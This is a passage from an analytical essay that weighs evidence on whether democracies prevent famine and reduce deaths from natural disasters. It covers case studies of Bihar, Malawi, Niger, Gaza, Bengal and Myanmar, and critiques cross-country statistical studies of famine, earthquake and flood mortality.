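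Nobody has produced a reliable death toll. Mousseau and Mittal write in *Free Market Famine* that thousands of children died of hunger, and the presenter introducing a report by the journalist David Hecht spoke of "untold numbers". Many children in Niger are malnourished even in good years, so it is hard to say how many deaths the crisis caused. Ó Gráda points out that aid agencies which depend on emergencies for funding also had an incentive to exaggerate. In the summer of 2005 there were warnings that 800,000 people could starve, but by late that year millet prices had fallen by almost half and the emergency had largely passed.

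Rubin applied a standard method for identifying famines and classified Niger's crisis as one. Some people who reject that label still think the suffering was severe, as in the Humanitarian Practice Network article *Niger 2005: not a famine, but something much worse*.

### A contract against famine

Alex de Waal, who studies famine in Africa, offered a different explanation of why some governments prevent famine in a 1997 book. He described an anti-famine political contract, formed when a popular movement establishes protection from famine as a right and forces a reluctant government to respect it. An election alone does not create such a contract. According to de Waal (2000), in *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine*, democratic institutions can lead the fight against famine, but their success depends on which political coalitions form and what strategies they use.

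The full contract requires some democracy, because people must be able to enforce it. De Waal accepts, however, that undemocratic rulers can make weaker commitments. He thinks Kenya escaped famine after a drought in the early 1980s because President Daniel arap Moi understood that his government would survive if it fed the cities and the central highlands. Such a commitment protects only the people whose support the ruler needs, and the ruler can withdraw it. The press can also help without full democracy. Myhrvold-Hanssen points to Nigeria in 1973–74, where fairly free newspapers helped bring relief to the drought-stricken north although politics was not very pluralistic.

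De Waal's idea fits Bihar better than Sen's does, because democracy neither created the obligation to provide relief nor guaranteed that officials would meet it. The Famine Codes put that obligation in writing under colonial rule, long before most Indians could vote. In 1967 an elected government honored them late and only in part, employing far fewer people on relief works than Maharashtra did six years later.

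Rubin argues that Malawi had an anti-famine contract too, and that it failed. He cites ministers' statements, a national poverty strategy full of food policies, and a constitutional clause that he reads as making the state responsible for providing enough food. This evidence is weak, because the clause promises equal opportunity of access to food, education, health services and much else, and none of these sources shows that a popular movement had forced the government to accept an obligation. Devereux and his co-author concluded that Malawi had no such contract. Rubin argues more convincingly that a contract between Malawians and their government could not bind the donors who controlled most of the money.

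### When the thesis cannot fail

Defenders of Sen can deny that these countries were real democracies or that they had real famines. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* counts Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as famines, but resolves the apparent contradiction by limiting Sen's claim to what de Waal calls "fully functioning democracies". Ó Gráda calls Niger a semi-democracy.

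This is a fair reply about Niger but a poor one about Malawi. Observers approved Malawi's election more than two years before the famine, and the monitoring group Freedom House found that the government generally respected press freedom in the famine year. Sen cannot easily attribute the famine to the youth of Malawi's eight-year-old democracy, because he credits India's democracy with ending famine as soon as it was established.

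Sen's thesis that functioning democracies do not have famines can become circular, as Daniel pointed out about Sen's use of Zimbabwe as an example. A reader who commented on Daniel's blog post willingly accepted the circularity, saying that no country with a famine can be a functioning democracy. The thesis is then true by definition and does not show what elections do.

Defenders of the claim that democracies prevent famine can also dismiss a counterexample by disputing whether it was a famine. Daniel listed "borderline democratic" Malawi among the countries that averted famine in 2002–03, while Rubin counts 2002 as a famine year there. A death-toll threshold would settle such disputes only if researchers chose it before looking at the cases and applied it to every kind of government.

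If the threshold for a famine is 1,000 excess deaths, Malawi contradicts Sen's thesis on Rubin's reading of the evidence but not on the lowest estimates. At 100,000, Malawi no longer counts, and Bihar counts only if its registered death rates are reliable, but Maharashtra's 130,000 deaths in 1972–73 are still an exception. At one million, none of these cases contradicts the thesis, but the famines of many autocracies no longer count either, including Sudan's in 1998, which killed up to 70,000 people by the estimate Ó Gráda cites.

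Daniel suggests a more useful version of the thesis, which separates a government's willingness to prevent famine from its ability to do so. Elections mainly affect willingness. Malawi's government was willing to act but could not pay for enough food, and some of its members had helped to empty the grain reserve. Niger's president was unwilling to admit the problem. India's government had the ability but became willing a few months later than it should have. A capable elected government that let large numbers of its voters starve would count against this version of the thesis.

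### The scale of the failures

Elected governments failed in all three cases, but on a far smaller scale than China's government did in 1959–61. Ó Gráda's low figure for China is 15 million deaths. The highest estimate for Malawi, 85,000, is less than 1 percent of that, and the 200,000 deaths implied by Bihar's doubtful records are about 1.3 percent.

China also had far more people, so death rates are a fairer comparison, and they narrow the gap considerably. Ó Gráda's estimate for China comes to 23 extra deaths per thousand people over three years. Bihar's registered deaths imply about 4 per thousand, and the Malawian survey with 122 deaths found about 6. On the worst available figures, then, the rates in Bihar and Malawi were about a sixth and a quarter of China's. On the figures that Dyson and Ó Gráda find more credible, the rates were a tiny fraction of China's.

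Elections do not fully explain this. In *The Ripple that Drowns?* (2007), Ó Gráda writes that public action, markets and food aid together tend to limit deaths in modern crises like those in southern Africa in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Autocracies can benefit from all three, as Banda's Malawi did in 1992. Niger lost up to a third of its people in a famine in 1931, when it was under French colonial rule and there was no comparable system of international relief.

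Openness probably made a difference, because food aid comes only when outsiders know that people are hungry. Malawi's ministers asked for help, and foreign reporters could film in Niger regardless of what its president said. In 1959, by contrast, China's leaders hid the famine from the rest of the world and went on exporting grain.

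## Famines counted across countries, and famines among people without a vote

Researchers studied Bihar, Malawi and Niger because something had gone wrong there, so these cases cannot show how often elected governments fail. Measuring that requires comparing many countries over many years, including those where nobody starved. The main comparisons reach different conclusions, partly because some count famines and others count deaths.

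### When doing nothing pays

Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argue in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* that an elected government may hesitate to prevent famine deaths, even if voters would punish it for them, because relief also loses votes. Buying grain at home raises food prices for everyone else, opening a protected market to imports reduces farmers' incomes, and taxpayers have to pay for food or public works. In their model, a government that wants only to stay in power compares the support it would lose by acting with the support it would lose by doing nothing.

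Suppose a drought threatens 3 percent of voters, and another 1 percent would abandon the government if it let those people die. If relief would raise food prices enough to drive away 6 percent, the government loses less support by doing nothing. If the drought threatens 20 percent of voters, the government loses at least that much support by doing nothing, and would probably lose less by providing relief. Free food from abroad also favors relief, because the government can feed the hungry without taking anything from its other supporters.

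An autocrat makes the same comparison but depends on a small elite, whose members rarely starve. If a famine ruins their farms and shops, the autocrat can compensate them individually while everyone else goes hungry. In their 2009 version, Plümper and Neumayer draw on selectorate theory, which implies that an elected government, if it acts, will choose relief that reaches everyone affected. They accept that autocrats may be more likely than elected governments to act, but expect more deaths under autocrats because their help reaches so few people.

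They illustrate the role of food aid with Bihar and North Korea. India's central government at first refused to help Bihar because it considered the state government incompetent, although the Congress party ran both. It later relied mainly on American grain. North Korea also received a lot of aid during its famine in the 1990s, but officials and the army took much of it, and some regions got none. By one estimate, between 600,000 and one million North Koreans died from 1995 to 2000, out of about 22 million.

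### Thirty-five deadly famines

Plümper and Neumayer tested the model on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. They counted deaths that EM-DAT attributes to famine or drought, and filled a few gaps from a list by Stephen Devereux. Only 35 of about 2,400 country-years had recorded famine deaths. Of these, 23 had fewer than 1,000 deaths each, and five had 100,000 or more each.

The study used a negative binomial model, which suits counts that are usually zero and occasionally very large. A second equation used rainfall and water supply to estimate which countries were unlikely ever to have famine deaths. The study also controlled for income, civil war, population and population density.

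Democracies had fewer famine deaths. Each additional point toward democracy on Freedom House's seven-point political rights scale was associated with about 54 percent fewer expected deaths. On Polity's full scale, each point was associated with about 14 percent fewer, but in a simpler version of the model the difference shrank to about 9 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

The results for food aid fit the model better. The effect of aid grew with the share of the population affected, about four times as fast in democracies as in autocracies. When a famine affects 16 percent of the population, the estimated coefficients imply that 100,000 tons of food aid reduces expected deaths by about 95 percent in a democracy and by about half in an autocracy. However, the study has no data on who received the food or how voters reacted. Democracies might also make better use of aid because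 they have more honest officials or let foreign relief workers move freely.

By the same estimates, about $125 more in annual income per person was associated with the same reduction in deaths as a one-point improvement in political rights. In a very poor country, modest economic growth might therefore protect people as much as a substantial political reform.

In the raw figures, nine of the 35 deadly famines (26 percent) occurred in democracies, which made up slightly less than a third of the sample. Deadly famines were therefore almost as frequent in democracies as one would expect if regime type made no difference. They killed fewer people on average in democracies, about 43,000 each compared with 82,000 in autocracies, but this comparison depends heavily on two events. Bangladesh in 1974, with an estimated 1.5 million deaths, accounts for about 70 percent of the autocratic total. Without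 it, the autocratic average falls to about 25,000, below the democratic one. Without Sudan in 1988 as well, the worst case in a democracy, the democratic average falls to about 17,000, again below the autocratic one.

The sample also omits North Korea, for which other data were missing, and starts a decade after China's famine. Including either would have made autocracies look much worse.

Plümper and Neumayer tested whether inaccurate death counts affected their results by re-estimating the model 1,000 times, each time changing about 15 percent of the famine tolls by up to half. The estimated effect of political rights stayed between 47 and 59 percent per point. This eases concern about careless counting more than concern about concealment, because a government that hides famine deaths does so consistently and may hide all of them.

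The number of people affected is a different problem, because an open country may report more people in need than a closed one with the same shortage. The open country's death toll will then look low for a famine of that size, and the model's estimate of how many lives democracy saved could include people who were never close to death.

### Capable governments

Burchi and Tridico (2010), in *Institutions, Famine and Inequality*, ran a similar test on 102 low-income and emerging countries between 1972 and 2006. They also took deaths from EM-DAT and political rights from Freedom House, and again one more point of political rights was associated with 54 percent fewer expected deaths. The two studies share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Burchi and Tridico also left out income, controlling instead for calories per person. That measure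 captures only part of the effect of wealth, so some of the effect they attribute to democracy may be due to wealth.

They also replaced political rights with World Bank ratings of how well countries are governed, which was their more original contribution. These ratings run from about −2.5 to +2.5 and cover only eight of the years from 1996 to 2006. A half-point improvement in control of corruption was associated with about 85 percent fewer expected deaths, and a half-point improvement in government effectiveness was associated with about 80 percent fewer. "Voice and accountability", the rating closest to a measure of democracy, had no significant effect.

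Effects this large should be treated with caution because they come from fewer than 500 country-years. Still, the pattern matches what happened in Malawi, where officials had the incentive to prevent famine but had let the grain reserve disappear. Burchi and Tridico tested each rating separately and left out political rights, so their results cannot show whether democracy saves lives partly by producing more capable governments.

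When democracies were analysed separately, only control of corruption and government effectiveness were associated with significantly fewer deaths. Among autocracies, political stability and "voice and accountability" were also associated with significantly fewer deaths. Autocracies that let people complain may therefore have fewer famine deaths, even if people there cannot vote.

### Counting famines instead of deaths

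Rubin's work on Malawi and Niger made him skeptical of Sen. In his 2008 dissertation, he tested whether famines occur less often in democracies, using several statistical models and measures of famine, and found no robust relationship. He challenged Sen again in a 2009 article that combined cross-country correlations with the cases of Bihar, Malawi and Niger.

This contradicts Plümper and Neumayer less than it seems to. A test of occurrence counts a famine that kills 50 people the same as one that kills 500,000. If elections mainly stop famines from growing, Rubin should find little difference in frequency while the other studies find a difference in deaths. Famines are also so rare that a statistical test could easily miss a real difference in frequency.

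Rubin also objected on theoretical grounds. Kofmel (2009), in *Olivier Rubin refutes the merits of democracy in famine protection*, quotes him as arguing that researchers list the ways democracy helps prevent famine without asking whether autocracy has better ones. An elected government may have to bargain with other parties, and relief money can end up paying for their pet projects. An autocrat who doesn't have to bargain might move food faster, but in 1959 China's government used the same freedom to take grain from villages that needed it.

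Africa should be a good place to study how often famines occur, since it has had most of the worst recent ones. Raffael Hueberli's essay *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* (World Peace Foundation, July 2025) covers the continent. *State legitimacy and famines in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Sutter, 2011) records whether 36 African countries had a famine in each year from 1980 to 2005. Famines were generally less likely where political institutions were better, though not every measure had a significant effect. Even so, 32 of the 126 famines occurred in countries classified as democracies on the basis of their Polity scores.

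Some of the 32 are doubtful, including South Africa under apartheid in 1986 and 1988, and Botswana in 1982. Jean Drèze uses Botswana as an example of successful famine prevention. If a researcher counts every serious food crisis as a famine, a government that feeds its people through a drought gets the same score as one that lets them die.

### Famine and free expression

Alex de Waal's *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) plots famines since 1900 against V-Dem's freedom of expression score for the country where each occurred. Very few struck countries that scored above their region's average. Most exceptions were in collapsed or very weak states, such as Somalia, or among minorities whom a government was targeting, such as Tigrayans in Ethiopia. Madagascar's hunger crisis was an anomaly that came from drought alone and killed far fewer people than the others.

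De Waal also compared India with six other often-studied countries. Among the seven countries' famines at scores of 0.5 or above, he found only one that killed 100,000 people or more, in southern Sudan in 1988. By Dyson's estimate of 130,000 deaths, the Maharashtra famine would seem to be a second. De Waal notes that it came as India was moving toward emergency rule, but the government did not declare the emergency until 1975, about two years after the famine ended.

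The association is striking, but de Waal's graphs do not control for income or war. They also omit the far more numerous country-years without famine, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk of famine at a given level of free expression. Civil war could explain part of the pattern, because governments at war often both censor the press and obstruct food supplies.

Censorship may make the association look weaker than it is. De Waal found that authorities in almost every country with a famine warning system try to stop it from working or manipulate its figures. If they succeed, some famines in closed countries never enter the data.

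### Ireland and Bengal

Sudan had a parliamentary government in 1988, when people starved in the south. The government was at war with rebels from the region, and fighting had prevented elections in much of it. Plümper and Neumayer expect a government in that position to have little reason to help, because the victims will not support it anyway and its supporters may approve of letting them starve.

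Ireland had been part of the United Kingdom for more than 40 years when its potato crop failed in 1845. It had a lively press and sent members to Parliament, but few Irish people could vote and British members greatly outnumbered Irish ones. About a million people died. Britain was not yet a democracy by modern standards, so the famine is weak evidence about democracies. But it does show that a state with an elected parliament and a free press can still have mass starvation in a region with little influence over the government.

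When famine struck Bengal in 1943, the British government decided how much scarce wartime shipping to use for grain. It answered to the British electorate, which by then included nearly all adults in Britain. Bengal had elected ministers, but most Bengalis could not vote for them, and the ministers did not control overseas imports. About three million people died, according to the World Peace Foundation. Sen's exclusion of colonial famines is consistent with his theory, since the victims could not vote out the government responsible.

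### Gaza, 2025

Israel holds competitive elections, but Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in them. Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, had not faced a legislative election since 2006. Israel went to war there after the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, and controlled almost all the food that entered. It let no supplies into Gaza from early March to mid-May 2025.

Whether the hunger that followed was a famine depended on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that aid agencies and governments use to rank hunger from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5. For an area to be in famine, its most severe classification, the IPC requires three things:

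- at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 percent of young children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, or 15 percent by arm measurements;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

On August 22, 2025, the IPC's Famine Review Committee concluded that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. The committee lacked robust figures for deaths from causes other than violence, but IPC rules allow a finding of famine on "reasonable evidence" if an area clearly meets two of the three thresholds and analysts can reasonably infer that it has met the third.

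Israel's foreign ministry rejected the finding, saying there was no famine in Gaza and accusing the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold to 15 percent and ignoring the death rate. The first accusation is weak, because the IPC already used the 15 percent threshold for arm measurements where better data were unavailable. The second is stronger, since the committee inferred the death rate from other evidence. But a government at war can make deaths harder to count when it controls access, and Israel also barred foreign journalists from entering Gaza independently.

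The two sides also disagreed about who was responsible. In *Rethinking current famine classification*, De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey attribute the rise in starvation and malnutrition to Israeli policies and military actions, including the denial of aid. Israel blamed Hamas for theft and the United Nations for failing to distribute supplies.

After the October ceasefire allowed more food into Gaza, the IPC published a new analysis of conditions there. It classified no part of the territory as being in famine, but placed all of it in phase 4, or emergency. About 77 percent of the population still faced high levels of acute food insecurity. De Zwarte and colleagues say that the IPC "retracted" the declaration in mid-December, but the IPC did not withdraw its August finding.

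### Should famine require a death rate?

De Zwarte and colleagues think the IPC should stop relying on a universal death rate. Before the war, Gaza had fewer than 0.1 deaths per 10,000 people a day, because its population was young and had reasonable health care. In a city of one million, that is fewer than ten deaths a day. Deaths would have to rise more than 20-fold, to 200 a day, to reach the famine threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, where normal death rates are much higher, a six- or sevenfold increase would be enough.

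The threshold is less unequal when measured in additional deaths. Somalia's normal rate implies about 30 deaths a day among a million people, so reaching the threshold of 200 a day takes about 170 more. Gaza would need about 190 more. A single death rate therefore works reasonably well for comparing how many people famines kill, but poorly for measuring how far a society is from its normal condition.

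Their objection about timing is stronger. In the western Netherlands under German occupation, food rations fell below 1,500 calories a day in late 1944, three months before deaths began to rise. Even in March 1945, the worst-hit Dutch cities would not have met the IPC's separate threshold for children under five, which is four deaths per 10,000 a day. About 3.4 infants per 10,000 were dying each day, four times the prewar rate. The rate among children aged one to four had risen sevenfold but was still only 0.5.

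De Zwarte and colleagues propose collecting earlier signs of distress, such as birth weight. Dutch babies whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy weighed about 300 grams less than babies born before the famine. Such signs would help relief agencies, which need to act before people die. Researchers comparing regimes would still need counts of the dead, and the dispute over Gaza shows how little agreement they can expect on those counts during a war.

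### Whose deaths count against a government

The people who went hungry in Gaza could not vote in Israeli elections, so their hunger does not refute the claim that elected leaders fear starving their own voters. Israelis could have voted against their government on Gazans' behalf, as British voters could have done for Bengal, but that depends on sympathy for people abroad or on the other side of a war. Sen's mechanism is more dependable because people who go hungry, or fear they might be next, can vote for the opposition themselves.

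The cross-country studies assign deaths to the country where the victims lived, so they cannot measure how democracies treat people they rule or besiege without giving them a vote. A database organized this way would list deaths in Bengal under India and deaths in Gaza under the Palestinian territories, whatever the British or Israeli government had done. The evidence that democracy reduces famine deaths therefore concerns a government's own voters, and it gives no reason to expect the same protection for people without a vote.

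## Deaths from earthquakes, storms and floods

Governments cause some famines, as China's did, so it is hard to separate a regime's role in starting the disaster from its role in the response. Earthquakes mostly avoid this problem, because governments cannot prevent them and seismologists measure their strength the same way everywhere. Fault lines also cross borders, as Quiroz Flores and Smith point out, so similar earthquakes strike countries with very different incomes and political institutions. If one such earthquake kills far more people than another, the difference must come from where people lived, what they had built, how the government responded, or luck.

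Storms are almost as good a test as earthquakes, but floods are a worse one because governments build dams and embankments that prevent some floods and shrink others. When researchers compare earthquakes, they usually account for population density as well as strength and depth, because some of the largest earthquakes strike places where hardly anyone lives, such as the Kuril Islands.

### Kahn's estimate

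The economist Matthew Kahn made the best-known estimate of democracy's effect on disaster deaths. In the 2003 working-paper version of *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, he compared 48 countries between 1980 and 1999, measuring democracy on Polity's scale from 0 to 10. The coefficient on democracy was −0.1377. This means that each extra point multiplies expected deaths by e^(−0.1377), or about 0.87, a reduction of 13 percent. The reductions compound, so for a country at the top of the scale compared with one at the bottom:

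e^(−0.1377 × 10) ≈ 0.25

If an autocracy with a score of 0 could expect 1,000 deaths, an otherwise identical country with a score of 5 could expect about 500, and one with a score of 10 about 250, which is 75 percent fewer than the autocracy. Real reforms are usually smaller than ten points, and a rise of three points would correspond to about a third fewer deaths.

Democracies nonetheless recorded more disasters than autocracies in Kahn's data. Geography and uneven reporting may each explain some of the difference. But uneven reporting probably did not create Kahn's finding of fewer deaths in democracies, because it raises the recorded deaths of open countries relative to closed ones and so makes democracy look less protective than it is.

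A more serious problem is that a few disasters account for a large share of deaths. A cyclone that struck Bangladesh in April 1991 killed 138,987 people, about 27 percent of the deaths in Kahn's sample. Bangladesh had held a free election two months earlier, after years of rule by a former army chief. Using the country's democracy score for 1991 therefore attributes the deaths to a government that had barely taken office, although earlier rulers had decided how many cyclone shelters to build. Because one storm caused so many of the deaths, changing one country's score for one year could affect the result.

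In the version published in 2005, which covers 73 countries up to 2002, Kahn also found fewer deaths in democracies. Richer countries lost fewer people to natural disasters than poorer ones, although they did not have fewer disasters. Countries with better scores for the rule of law, government effectiveness and control of corruption also had fewer deaths, so Kahn's results do not isolate elections as the cause.

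Yamamura (2012), in a comment also titled *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, disputed Kahn's unexpected finding that ethnically diverse countries had fewer disaster deaths. Yamamura re-estimated the relationship and found more deaths where a population was polarized between ethnic groups, but no such difference from the number and size of the groups alone. Yamamura did not dispute Kahn's finding about democracy.

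### Building for earthquakes

Most people who die in earthquakes die because buildings fall on them, so the main protection is a building code that officials enforce for decades beforehand. In *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011) asked why many governments fail to enforce such codes. They compared each country's earthquake deaths between 1960 and 2005 with how prone it is to earthquakes.

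Researchers have found that an earthquake of a given strength and location kills fewer people in countries that are more prone to earthquakes. This makes sense because a building code saves more lives for the same money where major earthquakes are more frequent. Suppose a code adds $100 million a year to construction costs and would save 5,000 lives in a major earthquake. If such an earthquake comes every 25 years, the code saves an average of 200 lives a year, at $500,000 each. If it comes every 500 years, the code saves ten lives a year, at $10 million each. In the second case, a government may reasonably spend the money on clinics instead, though thousands more people will then die when the earthquake comes.

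As the risk rose, governments responded more strongly in rich countries than in poor ones, in older democracies than in younger ones, and in autocracies with well-established ruling parties than in those with weak parties. Honest governments also responded more strongly than corrupt ones. Countries whose governments responded less had more deaths at every level of risk.

Differences within each regime type matter when comparing democracies with autocracies. An old democracy may enforce a building code because parties expect to compete in many more elections and voters have learned which promises to believe. In an autocracy, a ruling party that expects to outlive its leader has a similar reason to plan ahead. A long history of elections may therefore protect people from earthquakes more than elections alone.

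Corruption can make a good building code ineffective, since builders can bribe inspectors and save money on steel and concrete. Escaleras, Anbarci and Register, as summarized by Quiroz Flores and Smith, found more earthquake deaths in countries with more corrupt public sectors. According to *Gimme Shelter*, severe corruption in the Turkish construction industry produced unreliable buildings, and journalists attacked the government's emergency planning after a series of disasters in the 1990s. The criticism helped make the response to the 2003 Bingöl earthquake more efficient. But a better emergency response doesn't strengthen existing buildings, and two earthquakes in February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey.

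Even for earthquakes, the death toll is often uncertain. Officials first estimated that the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed about 230,000 people. A year later the prime minister announced a figure of 316,000, nearly 3.5 percent of the population, as McCarthy (2011) reported in *Haitian Death Toll Reveals Vulnerability of Poor Countries to Natural Disasters*. The revision added 86,000 deaths, about as many people as the Sichuan earthquake left dead or missing in 2008. The results of a statistical study that includes Haiti can depend noticeably on which figure its database uses.

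### What leaders stand to lose

If the estimates by Quiroz Flores and Smith are right, elected leaders have a strong reason to keep death tolls down. They followed 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004. Five disasters in one year, with no deaths, raised an autocrat's risk of losing office by about 20 percent but lowered an elected leader's risk by about 7 percent, perhaps because the disasters gave the elected leader a chance to hand out help and look competent. If the disasters killed 10,000 people, the elected leader's risk nearly doubled, while the autocrat's hardly changed.

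The estimated doubling applies to an extreme death toll. Tolls of 10,000 or more occurred in about 1 percent of all cases and in only 0.21 percent of cases in democracies. The model also uses the logarithm of deaths, so it assumes that the first 100 deaths endanger a leader about as much as the next 9,900. Very few democratic leaders have faced tolls large enough to test this assumption.

Quiroz Flores and Smith conclude that fewer people die in democracies because leaders anticipate these risks. Their evidence that fewer people die is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They related deaths in 150 countries to the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support keeps a leader in office, and allowed its effect to vary with income, population and the number of disasters. For a country with two or three disasters a year, 8 million people and an income of $1,600 per person, all near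 the middle of the sample, the published coefficients imply almost no difference in deaths between the smallest coalition and the largest. If the country instead has 10 million people and an income of $11,000 per person, they imply about 25 percent fewer deaths under the largest coalition than under the smallest.

Higher income seemed to save lives mainly where leaders needed broad support. A doubling of income was associated with about 12 percent fewer deaths in the countries with the largest coalitions, but higher income had no detectable benefit in those with the smallest, as selectorate theory predicts.

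When Quiroz Flores and Smith compared each country only with itself at other times, the effect of coalition size was no longer detectable. They attribute this to a lack of data, because few countries changed their institutions much during the period. A statistical method designed for variables that rarely change gave results similar to the original ones. Still, in comparisons between countries, effects attributed to democracy may come from a country's history or administrative traditions.

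### Democracy without capable institutions

In *Gimme Shelter*, a 2016 working paper covering 125 countries, Tove Ahlbom and Marina Povitkina tested whether democracy protects people when the state is too corrupt or disorganized to carry out its own decisions. They measured democracy with a V-Dem index that combines electoral democracy with how equally social groups share power and public services. They measured institutional quality with an index based on corruption, law and order, and the competence of the bureaucracy. Both indexes run from 0 to 10. The outcome was the number of people affected by each disaster, meaning those who needed urgent help such as food, shelter or medical care.

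Without controls, each additional point of democracy was associated with about 36 percent fewer people affected. The paper gives 56.5 percent because it converts the coefficient with the wrong sign. When Ahlbom and Povitkina controlled for income, institutional quality, population and the number of disasters, the reduction shrank to about 13 percent and was only weakly significant. Income had a larger effect, with about 39 percent fewer people affected for each doubling of income per person.

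They then let the effect of democracy depend on institutional quality. In the resulting model, one extra point of democracy changes the logarithm of the number affected by

0.471 − 0.106 × institutional quality.

In a country with an institutional quality of 2, each additional point of democracy went with about 30 percent more people affected (a combined coefficient of 0.259). At a quality of 8, it went with about 31 percent fewer (−0.377). The estimated effect is zero at a quality of about 4.4. The increase was statistically clear only below a quality of 3, about the level of Bangladesh, and the decrease only from about 6, the level of Poland. The 2017 journal version of *Gimme Shelter* reached the same conclusion.

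Ahlbom and Povitkina explain the result at the bottom of the scale by comparing Haiti with China. In both countries, poor enforcement of building codes led to widespread destruction. They argue that disorganization also hampered evacuation and relief in Haiti, while an autocratic government like China's may provide strong emergency help to protect its reputation.

But the number of people affected is a poor substitute for the number of deaths. A government that moves half a million people into shelters before a storm may save thousands of lives, yet those people count as affected because they need food and a bed. This could explain another odd result in the paper, that among autocracies and very unequal democracies, those with better institutions had more people affected. Open countries with weak administrations may also report more people in need because aid depends on those reports. The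 study supports the claim that elections are not enough without a capable state, but it is much weaker evidence that elections in a badly run country increase deaths.

As with coalition size, changes in democracy within a country had no significant effect on deaths. Storm shelters and roads last for decades, so a country that becomes more democratic one year will not have safer buildings the next.

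### Floods, corruption and war

Floods are the most common natural disasters, and their death tolls are as skewed as those of other disasters. *Nature, Socioeconomics and Flood Mortality* (Ferreira 2011) covers 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008. The floods killed 119 people on average, but one killed 138,000, more than half of all deaths in the sample.

Ferreira took her flood data from an archive at the Dartmouth Flood Observatory rather than from EM-DAT, which records events by their harm to people. The archive also measures each flood's size from its duration, area and rarity, so she could compare deaths in floods of similar magnitude. When she compared countries, a one-point improvement on a seven-level corruption scale was associated with about 18 percent fewer deaths, and a doubling of income with about 26 percent fewer.

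Both effects disappeared when Ferreira compared each country with itself over time. A country that became richer or less corrupt from one year to the next did not lose fewer people in a flood of a given size. The result also held when she left out cyclones, including the one that struck Bangladesh in 1991. These findings do not rule out that good government saves lives. She included no measure of democracy, and because annual changes in corruption are mostly small, her findings cannot show what happens when a country spends thirty years building an honest administration.

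Countries did have fewer and smaller floods as they grew richer, perhaps because they could pay for flood control. But lower corruption was associated with larger floods. Ferreira suggests that well-run countries may choose to let some land flood. After the Mississippi floods of 1993, more than 25,000 American homes moved off the floodplain. A flood can then cover more land but kill fewer people, which would look like a failure in a study that measured only the size of floods.

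In *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*, Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues (2025) used the same archive, along with satellite maps of the flooded areas, to examine 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018. They counted a flood that crossed a border once for each country. Their models included the severity and length of each flood, the number of people exposed, the terrain, income and local living standards. They then added political measures one at a time to see which improved the prediction of deaths.

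Two of the measures concerned democracy: how far citizens can choose and criticize their government, and whether social groups have equal access to public services. Another two measured government effectiveness and the rule of law. The last two measured deaths in armed conflict, one across the country over recent years and the other in the flooded area over the previous twelve months.

Armed conflict was the best predictor of deaths. Predicted deaths were also lower under more accountable and effective governments, but the difference was modest in a typical flood and larger at the upper end of the range of possible death tolls. This fits the evidence from famines, where elected governments were better at stopping a bad situation from getting much worse than at preventing it.

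Vesco and colleagues tested their models on new cases by estimating them on floods up to 2014 and then predicting deaths in 311 floods from 2015 to 2018. The conflict measures again did best, together with government effectiveness. The researchers also calculated how many deaths the model would predict if every country had New Zealand's political conditions, with income and the floods unchanged. The average fell 48 percent, from 92.57 deaths per flood to 48.32.

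The calculation behind that figure gives every country New Zealand's peace and competent administration as well as its democracy, so the figure does not isolate the effect of democracy. When Vesco and colleagues changed one political measure at a time, the reduction ranged from 4 to 48 percent. They caution that the measures overlap too much for the study to establish which institutions matter most. The absolute numbers are also uncertain, since floods in the test period killed only about a tenth as many people on average as those used to build the model.

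The study partly answers Ferreira's null result, because the political measures kept their influence in an additional test that compared countries with themselves over time. Vesco and colleagues think they have underestimated this influence, because good governments keep water away from towns and the models treat the number of people exposed as given. If an embankment protects 90,000 of the 100,000 people on a floodplain, the study compares deaths among the remaining 10,000 with deaths among 10,000 people elsewhere, and leaves out the government's protection of the other 90,000.

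War can plausibly increase deaths from floods by destroying roads and clinics, pushing families onto dangerous land, keeping aid workers out and stopping engineers from maintaining dams. In September 2023, heavy rain from Storm Daniel burst two dams above the Libyan city of Derna, and the flood may have killed more than 10,000 people. Experts blame much of the disaster on years of civil war and neglect.

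In *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (2025), their summary for general readers, Vesco and colleagues contrast Libya with Bangladesh. Millions of Bangladeshis evacuated before Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, and far fewer died than in comparable disasters decades earlier. Vesco and colleagues credit capable and accountable institutions for this. The role of accountability is doubtful, since V-Dem classed Bangladesh as an autocracy in 2020 and its last election had been far from fair. Bangladesh had built up its warning systems, shelters and trained volunteers under several kinds of government, and they still worked after elections stopped being competitive.

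### Myanmar and Cuba

Military rulers governed Myanmar when Cyclone Nargis struck the low-lying Irrawaddy delta in May 2008. They did not try to evacuate people beforehand, according to Quiroz Flores and Smith. Afterwards they kept survivors from seeking help in larger towns, and within a week soldiers were forcing people out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. The government also obstructed foreign aid. About 138,000 people died or went missing, almost as many as in the Bangladeshi cyclone of 1991.

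Quiroz Flores and Smith argue that this was a rational way for generals who feared protests to stay in power. Vesco and colleagues add that the government neglected ethnic minorities in the delta to weaken its opponents. The junta was secretive, so its motives are hard to establish, and some of its failures may have come from suspicion of foreigners or from incompetence. But incompetence cannot explain the breaking up of camps, which took soldiers and planning.

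Myanmar's rulers behaved similarly after a major earthquake killed more than 3,000 people in March 2025. The junta, which had overthrown an elected government in 2021, blocked humanitarian aid and kept attacking rebel territory that the earthquake had damaged, according to Nimesh Dhungana, a disaster researcher at the University of Manchester. The country was also in the middle of a civil war, so the aftermath reflects the effects of both autocracy and conflict.

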